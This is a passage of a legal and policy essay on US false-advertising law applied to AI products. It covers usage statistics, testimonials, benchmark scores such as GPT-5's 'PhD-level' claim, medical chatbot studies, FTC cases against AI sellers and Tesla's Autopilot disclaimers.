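The rules on testimonials support treating success stories as the point at which usage statistics start to imply that a use is safe or suitable. The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) treats an advertisement in which consumers describe a product's performance as a claim that the product is effective for the purpose shown. The advertiser needs the same evidence as if it had made the claim itself, and the testimonials don't count as that evidence. If a testimonial concerns a central feature of the product, the FTC will probably assume that readers take the result as typical.

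The agency illustrates this with an advertisement for heat pumps. Three customers truthfully say that their monthly bills fell by $100, $125 and $150, but the advertisement is misleading because fewer than 20% of buyers save $100 or more. Adding "Results not typical" isn't enough to correct this. The FTC tested that phrase and a stronger one in other advertisements and found that readers still took the results as representative. The seller has to disclose what customers can generally expect, such as average savings of $35 a month.

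For Santoso's story, the equivalent disclosure would be how often ChatGPT recognizes an emergency when someone describes one, how often it misses one, and how often it raises a false alarm. OpenAI gave no such figures in January. In July, at the media briefing on the launch, its vice president of health products, Ashley Alexander, said that in the company's evaluations the latest GPT-5 models correctly sent people to emergency care more than 99% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare. This is the right kind of evidence, but the FTC asks for expected results "in the depicted circumstances", and it is less clear whether the figure describes what happens when ordinary people type in a panic.

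In another example in the Guides, a company advertises a poll in which most users of its cake mix said their families couldn't tell the cake from a home-made one. The FTC treats the poll as a promise that ordinary buyers can expect the same. A percentage can therefore work as a testimonial when it measures what customers experienced. OpenAI's 55% doesn't, because it measures what people used AI for and not how things turned out.

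In one example, a weight-loss programme truthfully discloses that people who stay for six months typically lose 35 pounds. The disclosure still misleads because only a fifth of those who start stay that long. Usage statistics have a similar flaw. This week's count of 40 million people using ChatGPT leaves out those who gave up after a bad answer and those who became too ill to use it.

The Guides set out the FTC's interpretation of the law and don't bind courts. They cover only advertising and other promotional messages, and OpenAI would deny that a policy report is either. Some testimonials also imply nothing about typical results. When three people leaving a cinema praise a film, everyone understands that these are three opinions. A count of users without any of their comments probably isn't an endorsement, although the FTC defines the term broadly enough to include a film of a famous golfer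 silently hitting a sponsor's ball. The FTC does recognise that popularity influences people, and in the same Guides it calls it deceptive to buy fake followers to impress customers or investors. OpenAI's figures aren't fake, so this shows only that a false usage statistic could break the law even without a user's story attached.

### Microsoft's 67, 70 and 75 percent

The nearest precedent for AI is *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), a National Advertising Division case about an AI assistant for office work. The self-regulator examined Microsoft's figures for how many users "say they are more productive" with Copilot: 67% after six weeks, 70% after ten and 75% after more than ten. Microsoft had asked 885 people who used Copilot at work to rate, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed with statements about its benefits. Those who had used it longest reported the largest benefits.

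Although the survey did produce those percentages and Microsoft had written "say", the division found the claim unsupported. In its view, the exact percentages and time periods made the sentence an objective claim about productivity, despite the word "say". The survey had measured whether people felt more productive, and the division thought their answers might reflect the common expectation that Copilot raises productivity. Microsoft replied that people must perceive a benefit before they will use a tool and gain from it, which is reasonable but doesn't show that they gained. The division recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but said it would follow the recommendations.

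The division didn't discuss another possible weakness. People who found Copilot useless had more time to abandon it by the tenth week than by the third, so some of the rise from 67% to 75% could come from disappointed users leaving, as in the FTC's weight-loss example.

The decision helps critics of OpenAI's report on the question of proof. If a survey of satisfied users can't show that a product works, neither can a count of people who typed a question. The decision helps them less on the question of what OpenAI claimed. Microsoft's sentence mentioned productivity, so the division only had to infer that a claim about feeling productive implied one about being productive. "More than 40 million turn to ChatGPT every day with healthcare questions" doesn't mention any benefit, so a regulator would need the stories, or a survey of readers, to show that it implied one. The division also relied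 on its own reading of the website instead of surveying what people understood, and a company that took the FTC to court over a similar finding could challenge that more strongly.

In the same decision, the division accepted usage data as evidence on a different point. It found that Microsoft's descriptions of Copilot implied that there were no material limits on the files it could handle, when there were limits on length, type and number. Microsoft produced diagnostic records showing that very few users ran into these limits, and the division concluded that they didn't affect how people use the product. Usage records are good evidence of how people use a product, but weak evidence that it does its job well.

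### In defence of publishing the figures

OpenAI has a good case for publishing these numbers. They are true, as far as anyone knows. Doctors need to know that many of their patients consult a chatbot before an appointment, and regulators need some idea of the scale of use to set priorities. Researchers outside the company can't count the messages themselves. Even Winters's lawyers rely on OpenAI's figures to argue that the product endangers the public.

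Popularity is also a poor proxy for quality, and people know it. As TechRadar's writer points out, people searched Google for their symptoms for well over a decade before they had chatbots, and few of them thought the number of searches proved the results reliable. If regulators treated all breakdowns of users by purpose as promises that the product suits those purposes, lawyers would tell companies to stop publishing them. The public would then know less about how people use AI, including about worrying uses.

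This is a strong argument for leaving bare counts alone, but it does little to defend the January report as a whole, because a company can inform doctors and researchers without printing only the stories that ended well. OpenAI could have kept every figure and added a paragraph on how often the answers are wrong. It could also have included one patient whom the chatbot misled, and doctors would have learned more from that than from another success story.

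The company's executives have used popularity to answer a question about safety. When a reporter at the July briefing asked about the Winters lawsuit, Alexander suggested that people "zoom out", because hundreds of millions of people already go to the internet every day for health information and AI can make what they find clearer. Alexander then described testing by physicians and gave the 99% figure, so popularity was only part of the answer. But it is hard to maintain that usage figures have no bearing on whether a product is safe when an executive answers a question about safety by starting with one.

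### Whether a report or a paper counts as advertising

This matters legally only if the report is commercial speech. Under the First Amendment, the government may ban misleading commercial speech outright, but it has far less power to restrict a company's contributions to public debate, even when they are wrong.

The leading case is *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983. Youngs, a condom maker, wanted to mail pamphlets to the public, but a federal statute on contraceptive advertising prohibited it. One pamphlet, "Plain Talk about Venereal Disease", discussed condoms in general and named the company only at the bottom of the last page. Youngs conceded that the pamphlets were advertisements, they referred to a product, and the company had an economic motive. The Court held that none of these features was enough alone, but that together they strongly supported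 treating the pamphlets as commercial speech, even though they dealt with an important public issue. It still found the ban unconstitutional as applied to the pamphlets, which were truthful.

The January report resembles "Plain Talk" in that it deals with a real public problem and comes from a company that sells something that might help. Unlike Youngs, OpenAI names its product on nearly every page. But OpenAI would deny that the report is an advertisement, and it could point to five policy proposals that would not normally be in one. The launch two days later makes OpenAI's economic motive easier to show. Internal emails about the timing would probably matter more than anything in the text.

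California's courts have gone further. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of mistreating workers in its suppliers' Asian factories. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university presidents. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the state's consumer protection laws, alleging that these statements were false. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the statements were commercial speech. It asked whether the speaker was in business, whether the intended audience included customers or people likely to influence them, such as reporters, and whether the message made factual statements about the speaker's own business or products. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question, and the parties settled for $1.5 million.

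OpenAI is headquartered in California, where a court applying *Kasky v. Nike* would probably treat the report's figures and stories as commercial speech, because the company sells subscriptions, gave the report to Axios before anyone else, and stated facts about its own product. The policy requests have stronger protection, since asking the government to change its rules is among the most strongly protected kinds of speech. OpenAI might argue that the two parts are inseparable and that the whole report therefore deserves full protection. In 1989 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about a company that sold housewares at parties in student dormitories and mixed in advice on running a home, because nothing forced the company to combine the two. OpenAI could likewise have asked for new device rules without telling Santoso's story in the same document.

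Three of the seven judges dissented in *Kasky*, partly because Nike's opponents could say what they liked while Nike risked a lawsuit for every mistake in its replies. The same worry applies to AI, because a company can hardly join a debate about chatbots and health without describing its own chatbot. Self-regulators don't face this problem, because they aren't the government. The National Advertising Division found Microsoft's productivity figures in an article on the company's website about AI adoption. The division's rules define advertising to include paid messages that aim to persuade people of a product's "value or usefulness", which would cover many usage reports.

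Research papers come less close to implying that a use is safe or suitable. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, studied the chatbot's consumer users from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The paper describes classifying a representative sample of conversations with an automated system designed to protect privacy. Most of the team work or worked at OpenAI, so the company has an obvious interest in the results. But other economists can criticise the method because the paper explains it, and the paper's purpose is to report how people use the product. On the scale above, it is a count of users by purpose.

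Courts are reluctant to treat work like this as advertising. In 2013 a federal appeals court in New York dismissed a false advertising claim over a journal article that compared two treatments for premature babies' lungs, although a manufacturer had sponsored the research. The judges thought scientists should settle an ongoing scientific disagreement, as long as the authors had described their data and methods accurately.

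A company can still turn a neutral finding into a claim when it announces the research. In its post *How people are using ChatGPT*, which introduced the paper to the public, OpenAI describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations and adds that "access to AI should be treated as a basic right". That is a political opinion, and no regulator could or should object to it. It would be different if OpenAI had used the paper's figures to reassure people with chest pain that many others also ask ChatGPT about it. In the R.J. Reynolds case, the FTC objected to what the tobacco company told the public about a heart disease study, not to the scientists who conducted it.

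## When capability claims and benchmark scores imply reliable performance

A benchmark score makes a claim about quality, unlike a count of users. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and a high score gives people reason to expect good work on untested tasks. Large developers usually did get the results they publish, so disputes over these claims tend to be about whether the results also support what readers inferred from them.

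### What a seller must know before making a claim

The FTC's policy statement on substantiation, attached to its Thompson Medical decision, is based on the idea that anyone who makes an objective claim about a product also implies having good grounds for it. A company breaks the law if it has no reasonable basis for a claim when the advertisement runs. If later tests prove the claim true, the agency may decide not to sue or may write a narrower order, but the company has still broken the law. The agency concedes that companies are unlikely to have proof of an implied claim they don't think they made, but it expects them to notice how a reasonable person would read the advertisement.

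An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have those tests. If the advertisement doesn't indicate any level of proof, the FTC decides how much is reasonable by weighing six factors, which lawyers call the Pfizer factors after a 1972 decision about a sunburn treatment that Pfizer sold. They are the type of claim, the type of product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true claim, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable.

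Most of these factors would count against Larkfield, the invented chatbot company whose commercial shows a father with a feverish child. Its implied claim concerns health, a parent can't check the answer, and false reassurance could kill a child. A true claim would be very valuable to families who live far from a doctor, which is a reason not to demand impossible proof. But a trial with a few hundred parents would cost very little compared with training a large model, and paediatricians would probably want to see one. If Larkfield had advertised help with birthday invitations, a sensible in-house test would be enough.

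Health and safety claims face a stricter standard. The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, which also covers health apps, calls for "competent and reliable scientific evidence". For a claimed health benefit, FTC staff generally expect randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to use the product or not and compare the two groups. The guidance doesn't have the force of law, but the staff drew it from more than 200 cases since 1998.

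In the best-known of those cases, *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, Judge Srinivasan (2015) describes how the pomegranate juice company POM spent more than $35 million on medical research and then advertised the favourable results. In one study, ten patients drank the juice for a year and nine did not, and a measure of plaque in the drinkers' arteries fell by up to 30%. Two larger randomised studies, with 73 and 289 patients, found no significant difference. Both were finished by 2006, but POM still used the 30% figure in a $1 million campaign in 2008 and 2009. Its advertising for a study of erectile dysfunction reported a one-question survey on which the juice did fairly well and left out the established fifteen-question measure, on which the juice made no detectable difference.

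The FTC found 36 of POM's advertisements and promotional pieces deceptive, and the appeals court in Washington upheld the finding of liability. Lawyers distinguish an efficacy claim, that a product works, from an establishment claim, that science has shown it works. A company that makes a general establishment claim needs evidence that would satisfy scientists in the relevant field. POM had described some of its studies as "promising" or "preliminary", but the Commission thought readers would take such words as praise. The court agreed that POM needed at least one randomised trial before claiming that its products treat or prevent a disease, but rejected the Commission's blanket demand for two.

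An AI developer could do much the same as POM without inventing any results, by running a dozen benchmarks and publishing only the four on which its model leads.

A sound study can also fail to support a claim because it measured something else. The guidance describes an invented advertisement for brain-training software in which a man tries to remember where he left his keys. In a proper trial, users had improved on three laboratory tests of working memory, which people use to work with numbers in their heads. Remembering where one left one's keys relies on a different kind of memory, so the trial doesn't support the advertisement. The staff tell companies to check that a study tested the product they sell, on people similar to their customers, who used it as customers will, and that it measured the advertised benefit.

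Benchmark conditions often differ from ordinary use. A developer may run the test with the model set to think for longer than it does for free users. Experts may write the questions and include all the facts needed for an answer. The score records whether the model answered correctly, not what a person would have done with the answer.

### The FTC's AI cases

Workado sold a detector of AI-written text that it claimed was 98 percent accurate, mostly to people checking marketing copy and other ordinary prose. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the model behind the detector worked reliably only on academic writing and correctly classified about 53 percent of other AI-generated text. *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025), by the consumer group Truth in Advertising, quotes the complaint's further allegation that someone else built the model and trained it on abstracts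 of scholarly articles, and that Workado never tested it on the text its customers submitted. The 98 percent figure may have been accurate for abstracts.

The lower figure, 53 percent, covers only text that an AI wrote, so Truth in Advertising isn't quite right to call it barely better than a coin toss. A detector that flagged 53 percent of AI text would be useful if it never flagged human writing, but worthless if it also flagged half of all human writing. Customers need to know both rates, and Workado's single "accuracy" figure obscured the difference between them.

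Workado paid no penalty, but the FTC's final order requires it to have competent and reliable evidence before it makes any claim about how well its detectors work. The evidence must be sufficient in quality, quantity and "timeliness", which is sensible because new AI models appear every few weeks. Workado must also post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim.

DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC (2024) alleged that the company's employees had not tested the quality or accuracy of the legal documents and advice it sold. It also alleged that a glowing quotation on the company's website, credited to the Los Angeles Times, came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for young writers. According to the FTC's announcement of the final order, the company had also hired no lawyers to check the output. DoNotPay paid $193,000. It neither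 admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The company may no longer advertise an online service as performing like a lawyer "or any other type of professional" without evidence.

All five commissioners supported that order. Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, wrote separately that he doubted protecting lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company built a computer that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised a less capable one. The problem was the lack of evidence, so a company can compare its software with a professional once it has evidence for the comparison.

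Evolv makes AI scanners that screen for weapons at the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals, and schools account for half its business. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that the company had falsely promised to detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After school officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, it had what the FTC called "a 50% false alarm rate", which could mean either that half of its alarms were false or that half of the people passing through set it off. Evolv agreed not to misrepresent its scanners' accuracy or test results, and to let certain schools cancel their contracts.

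IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". According to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that tests such software, undermined these claims. The company also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people. Since January 2025, an FTC order has required the company to have reliable test results before making claims about accuracy or bias. The case was unusual because an independent benchmark existed and contradicted the company's claims.

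Air AI sold small businesses an AI agent that would supposedly replace their sales staff "without having to be trained, managed, or motivated". The FTC's complaint, as quoted in DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025), alleges that the agent often couldn't place outbound calls, schedule appointments or record an email address, and that customers had to script answers to every possible question. Some reportedly lost as much as $250,000. In the settlement, which the FTC announced in March 2026, Air AI's operators accepted a ban on selling business opportunities and an $18 million judgment, of which they will pay $50,000 because they can't afford the rest.

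### Texas and the hallucination rate

States can bring similar cases. In 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes for doctors and nurses, in its publicity's words, "so they don't have to". At least four Texas hospitals used the software, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe" one below one in 100,000, which is the same figure.

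Paxton called the figures "likely inaccurate". Under the agreement, Pieces must explain clearly what its metrics mean or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces paid nothing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately.

Outsiders can't tell who was right, because the figure depends on things a hospital buyer wouldn't know, such as who decided which errors were severe and whether the rate was per note, sentence or word, which would give very different results. If reviewers examine *n* outputs and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support "less than one in 100,000", they would have to check around 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. At a minute each, that would take a clinician 5,000 hours,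 or two and a half years of full-time work. Pieces may have done this or used a less laborious method, but a buyer who sees such a number should ask how it was measured.

### Why the defendants have been small

DoNotPay, Workado and Air AI were small sellers, and IntelliVision was a specialist supplier. Evolv is bigger, with scanners in more than 800 schools. The largest defendant is probably Cox Media Group, a broadcaster that offered a marketing tool called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to pick up conversations near people's smart devices. The FTC alleged that Cox had no such tool and was reselling email lists. The FTC (2026) completed its orders against Cox and two smaller firms in August, for a total of $930,000. According to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), Cox was the agency's thirteenth case since 2024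 about exaggerated AI claims.

None of the companies in these cases develops a leading general-purpose model. Benesch's *One Year In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration* (2025) mentions an FTC inquiry into chatbots from Alphabet, Meta, Snap and OpenAI, but that inquiry concerned the risks to children who use them as companions and had led to no complaint by October 2025. In its July 2026 proposed statement, the FTC used the big developers' marketing as evidence but did not accuse any of them of a false performance claim.

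The legal standard is the same for small sellers and frontier labs, but the FTC's cases against small sellers may have been easier to bring. Those sellers had either no evidence or evidence that plainly contradicted their claims, and most settled quickly. A frontier lab that advertises a benchmark score almost always has the score, so the FTC would have to prove that the public understood the advertisement to claim something broader, against a company that can afford years of litigation.

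### "PhD-level" GPT-5

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 by comparing GPT-3 to a high-school student and GPT-4 to a college student. He said talking to the new model was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything".

OpenAI had test results to support the phrase "PhD-level", including a score on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Rein and colleagues (2023), who created the test, found that people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant subject got about 65% right, while skilled non-experts with unlimited web access got 34%. The strongest version of GPT-5 scored 88% on a selection of these questions. The comparison is rough because the experts answered a wider set, but for questions of this sort "PhD-level" was, if anything, an understatement.

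The phrase "in anything" goes much further. Someone with a tax problem or a rash could reasonably infer that GPT-5 would handle it as well as a specialist. People also expect experts to do things that a multiple-choice test doesn't measure, such as admitting when they don't know something or completing a month-long project without losing track of it. Soon after the launch, users shared examples of GPT-5 repeatedly answering that "blueberry" contains three b's. This error has little bearing on its ability in chemistry, but people told that it was a "PhD-level expert" would not have expected it.

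OpenAI could defend the remark as puffery, and "in anything" does sound like sales exaggeration. The defence is weaker for "PhD-level", which a company can test and which resembles the comparison with a professional in the DoNotPay order. It would not help much that Altman was speaking at a launch event, since the FTC's staff count press interviews and conference appearances as advertising. OpenAI would face the most legal risk if it repeated the phrase beside a particular use, such as reading blood test results.

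Blind comparisons of real work would help close the gap, and OpenAI published some the following month in its GDPval benchmark. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own jobs, and other professionals compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. GPT-5 matched or beat the human roughly four times in ten. In December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71% for its successor, GPT-5.2. This kind of test is much closer to what the public takes "expert" to mean, although the tasks were well specified and came with the necessary files. Customers would still need to know how bad the losing answers were, and whether someone without the training could have spotted them.

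### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its AI system, MAI-DxO, with a group of generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%, respectively.

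The results are impressive, and the test is better than a multiple-choice exam because the system had to work out what to ask. Microsoft also improved the comparison with physicians. In a 2025 version of the research, they scored only about 20% when they weren't allowed to look anything up. Some of the rise to 36% presumably comes from letting them work a little more as they would in practice, though generalists would normally also refer such a patient to a specialist.

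The study tested a research system on written cases, but a member of the public who reads the headline, or just the word "superintelligence", may infer that AI diagnoses patients better than doctors do, and that Microsoft's Copilot will therefore be right about their headache. A simulated patient doesn't forget to mention a medicine, misjudge how long the pain has lasted, or feel embarrassed, as a real one might. The journal also selects cases in which something is seriously wrong, so a high score on them is little evidence of how often the system would raise false alarms.

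False alarms matter because most people with a symptom are not seriously ill. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people ask a chatbot about a headache and ten of them have a dangerous condition. A system that catches nine of the ten but wrongly alarms 5% of the rest would send about 500 people to hospital unnecessarily. The emergency cases in Microsoft's study are more ordinary, which somewhat narrows the gap between test cases and everyday use, but the real test would be a trial of the product on sale. Researchers would randomly assign patients with everyday complaints to the chatbot or their usual sources of help, then count the missed emergencies and needless visits and record what people did.

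### What happens when the public uses the models

Bean and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to such a trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do on a five-step scale, from looking after oneself at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was often a search engine.

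When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in at most 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming a condition, which the control group did in 47% of cases.

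The conversations explain some of the difference. People left out important details, and when the chatbot suggested several conditions, including the right one, they didn't always pick it. Two people who described similar symptoms of bleeding on the brain got opposite advice, one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The study also used AI models as simulated patients. They did better than the real people, and their results did not predict how the real people would fare, which is a reason for caution about Microsoft's simulated cases too.

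There are fair objections to relying on this study today. The participants were acting out a scenario with nothing at stake, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms more or less carefully. All three models date from 2024, and current models know far more and can ask better follow-up questions, which might fix part of the problem. But the tested models already had good medical knowledge, so a higher score on a knowledge test wouldn't show that the problem had gone away.

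Newer evidence on the products themselves is mixed. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health soon after its January launch, using variations of 60 clinician-written scenarios to produce 960 responses. The chatbot recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended too little urgency in 52% of the cases that doctors considered emergencies, including some patients heading for respiratory failure. OpenAI's 99% figure from July looks far better, and much of the difference may be due to progress in the models, since that figure concerned later ones. The choice of emergencies probably matters as well, because a stroke with a drooping face is far easier to recognise than slowly worsening breathing. About 300 emergencies without a miss would statistically support "more than 99%", but 300 that resemble what frightened people type are much harder to find.

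### One correct answer and many

Models can also answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, which a single score doesn't show. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), by a team at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when an answer counted as correct only if the model was right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of the question.

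If the models had failed the same 3% of questions every time, the stricter count would have stayed at about 97%. It fell, so many of the errors were on questions the models could also get right. If mistakes occur at random, a model with a 97% chance of being right on each attempt will get five attempts in a row right only about 86% of the time.

Most people would read "97% accurate" as what to expect from the product in general, which is roughly right for someone who asks one question. But a business that has the model check every invoice, or a patient who asks about the same medicine every week in slightly different words, depends on the lower figure. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure how well a model can perform and hide how badly it can perform. They also found that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and that extra reasoning helped much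 less with visual perception than with text. So an excellent score on written questions is weak evidence for the reliability implied by a demonstration in which somebody photographs a pill.

The exam deliberately targets weak spots, so its results don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. It is more useful as a warning against inferring reliability from benchmark scores. All five leading models scored very well on the usual measure, so a buyer comparing them on that measure would have missed these weak spots.

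### Warnings as capability claims

AI developers also describe their models' abilities when they warn people about the models' dangers. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Journalists reported that the model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI published it in full that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI may have been entirely sincere, and it called the decision an experiment, but the publicity told more people that its software wrote convincing prose than most advertisements could have.

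A warning and a fitness claim need different evidence, even when they concern the same skill. People who test for danger want to know the worst a model could do, so they may give it expert help, many attempts and no safeguards. If it breaks into a computer network once in twenty tries, the network's owner should worry, but a company that wants to use it for security testing would want to know about the nineteen failures. A reader who goes from "dangerously good at hacking" to "good at protecting my business" is mistaking the best the model can do for what it does reliably. If a sales team encourages that step, for example by quoting the warning in a pitch to a bank, the developer should need evidence of how the model performs on the kind of work the bank does.

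Holding the warnings themselves to that standard would be a mistake. The Pfizer factors favor a low standard, because a true warning can prevent great harm and a mistaken one usually leads only to some needless precaution. Developers would also be foolish to wait for proof that a model can help someone make a biological weapon before warning about it. Companies keep inviting regulators to restrict their products, which is hard to explain if every warning is marketing.

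A developer can still be exact about what it knows. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, it said that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that requires them, only that it could no longer rule this out. Headline readers may still miss such a qualification, since POM's customers apparently took the word "preliminary" as good news.

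## Whether disclaimers and terms of use correct a misleading impression

AI developers put warnings on almost everything they publish. Someone who asks ChatGPT a health question may pass a warning in the launch post, another in small type beside the chat box, another in the answer itself and several more in the terms of service. Whether any of these corrects a misleading impression depends on whether and when people see it, and on whether it contradicts the specific thing they believe.

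### The clear-and-conspicuous standard

US advertising law lets a seller qualify a claim if the qualification is clear and conspicuous. FTC staff explained this standard in 2014, after sending warning letters to more than 60 companies, including 20 of the country's 100 biggest advertisers. They check whether the disclosure is easy to read, plainly worded, placed where people are likely to look, and close to the claim it modifies. They also said that a footnote cannot take back what the headline claims.

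The staff do not prescribe a font size. They consider a disclosure adequate if people notice, read and understand it. They say an advertiser who struggles to write one should consider whether the claim itself is the problem. The FTC's *.com Disclosures* (2013) similarly advises online advertisers to put the limit into the claim, where practical, instead of adding a separate note. A line such as "Write down your child's symptoms for the doctor" needs no separate note because it already presents the product as a way to record symptoms for a doctor.

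Under the agency's 1983 statement on deception, a seller that first attracts a buyer with a deceptive claim may have broken the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. This is a risk for chatbot makers, because many of their warnings appear only after someone has opened the product.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Corpay, Inc* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit upheld a ruling against a company that sold fuel cards to businesses. One advertisement promised five cents off every gallon and named six big brands that accepted the card, including Chevron and Texaco, but tiny print at the bottom excluded those six brands from the discount. Customers with another card that carried a five-cent promise saved an average of a tenth of a cent. According to Carlton Fields' *False Ad Suit Shows Need for Clear, Conspicuous Disclosure*, the court thought the print was too small for anyone to have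 read, and parts of it were vague or contradictory.

Corpay lost even though its own expert found that fewer than 2% of customers complained about the discounts. A low complaint rate shouldn't reassure an AI developer, because a person whom a chatbot wrongly told not to worry has no reason to complain if they get better anyway.

The court also upheld an order that bars Corpay from putting fee disclosures behind a hyperlink and requires it to make them "unavoidable". The order could go beyond the legal minimum because of Corpay's record, so other advertisers don't have to meet that standard. But a regulator could ask for something similar from a developer that had disclosed a chatbot's limits only in its terms of service.

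The ordinary standard depends on what people understand, so a copy test can measure whether a warning meets it. In the invented Larkfield test, 52% of parents took the commercial to mean that the chatbot could decide whether a child needs a doctor, compared with 23% of the control group. Suppose researchers show the commercial to two more groups of 200 parents, with a different warning for each. One group sees "Larkfield can make mistakes" in small type for three seconds, and 49% still understand the commercial that way. The other group hears the announcer say "Larkfield can't tell you whether your child needs a doctor", and only 30% do.

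The three-point drop with the small type is well within the margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't evidence that the small type had any effect. The spoken warning removed most of the implied claim, but it also made the commercial incoherent, so Larkfield would do better to film a different one.

### Tesla's names and Tesla's warnings

The fullest precedent for a written warning that contradicts a product's name comes from cars. Tesla sold driver-assistance features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Neither lets the driver stop paying attention, and Tesla said so in writing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, thought the written warning made things worse.

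The California DMV's *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc* (2022) alleged that Tesla's disclaimer contradicted the features' names and "does not cure the violation". The disclaimer stated that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". Tesla's website had also described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

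At a hearing in June 2024, Tesla defended the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" by pointing to its many disclosures about supervision, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports. It also argued that "capability" referred to what the cars would do one day, after software updates. The administrative law judge, Juliet Cox, let the case continue, held a five-day hearing in July 2025, and concluded that November that both names were misleading.

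Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* gives the most detail on the judge's reasoning, though Electrek is a trade site openly hostile to Tesla's marketing. The judge called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", and rejected the argument about the future because Tesla had written in the present tense. She did not find "Autopilot" plainly false. Tesla had long said that the word evokes aeroplane systems that still need a pilot. But she thought the company was using an ambiguous word to mislead people while keeping some deniability. The Daily Dot quotes her as writing that a reasonable consumer would probably believe that a car with the full self-driving feature could travel safely without a driver's "constant, undivided attention".

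Earlier research was consistent with the surveys the judge had before her. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, asked about 2,000 American drivers what they thought they could safely do with driver-assistance systems, giving them only the systems' names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other maker's system. The other names served roughly as a control group, which suggests that the word "Autopilot" itself accounted for the gap of about 15 points.

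Cox proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. She decided against ordering compensation because the case had not established a measurable financial loss. The department adopted her findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect. The department confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using the word in its Californian marketing, so it did not suspend either licence.

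Tesla had by then renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It could therefore keep the name that the judge thought plainly false by adding a word in brackets, but had to drop the one the judge thought only ambiguous. Unlike the old disclaimer, the added word is part of the name, so nobody can read the name without it. A sceptic would answer that "full" and "supervised" contradict each other, and that the department accepted what is still a very short disclaimer.

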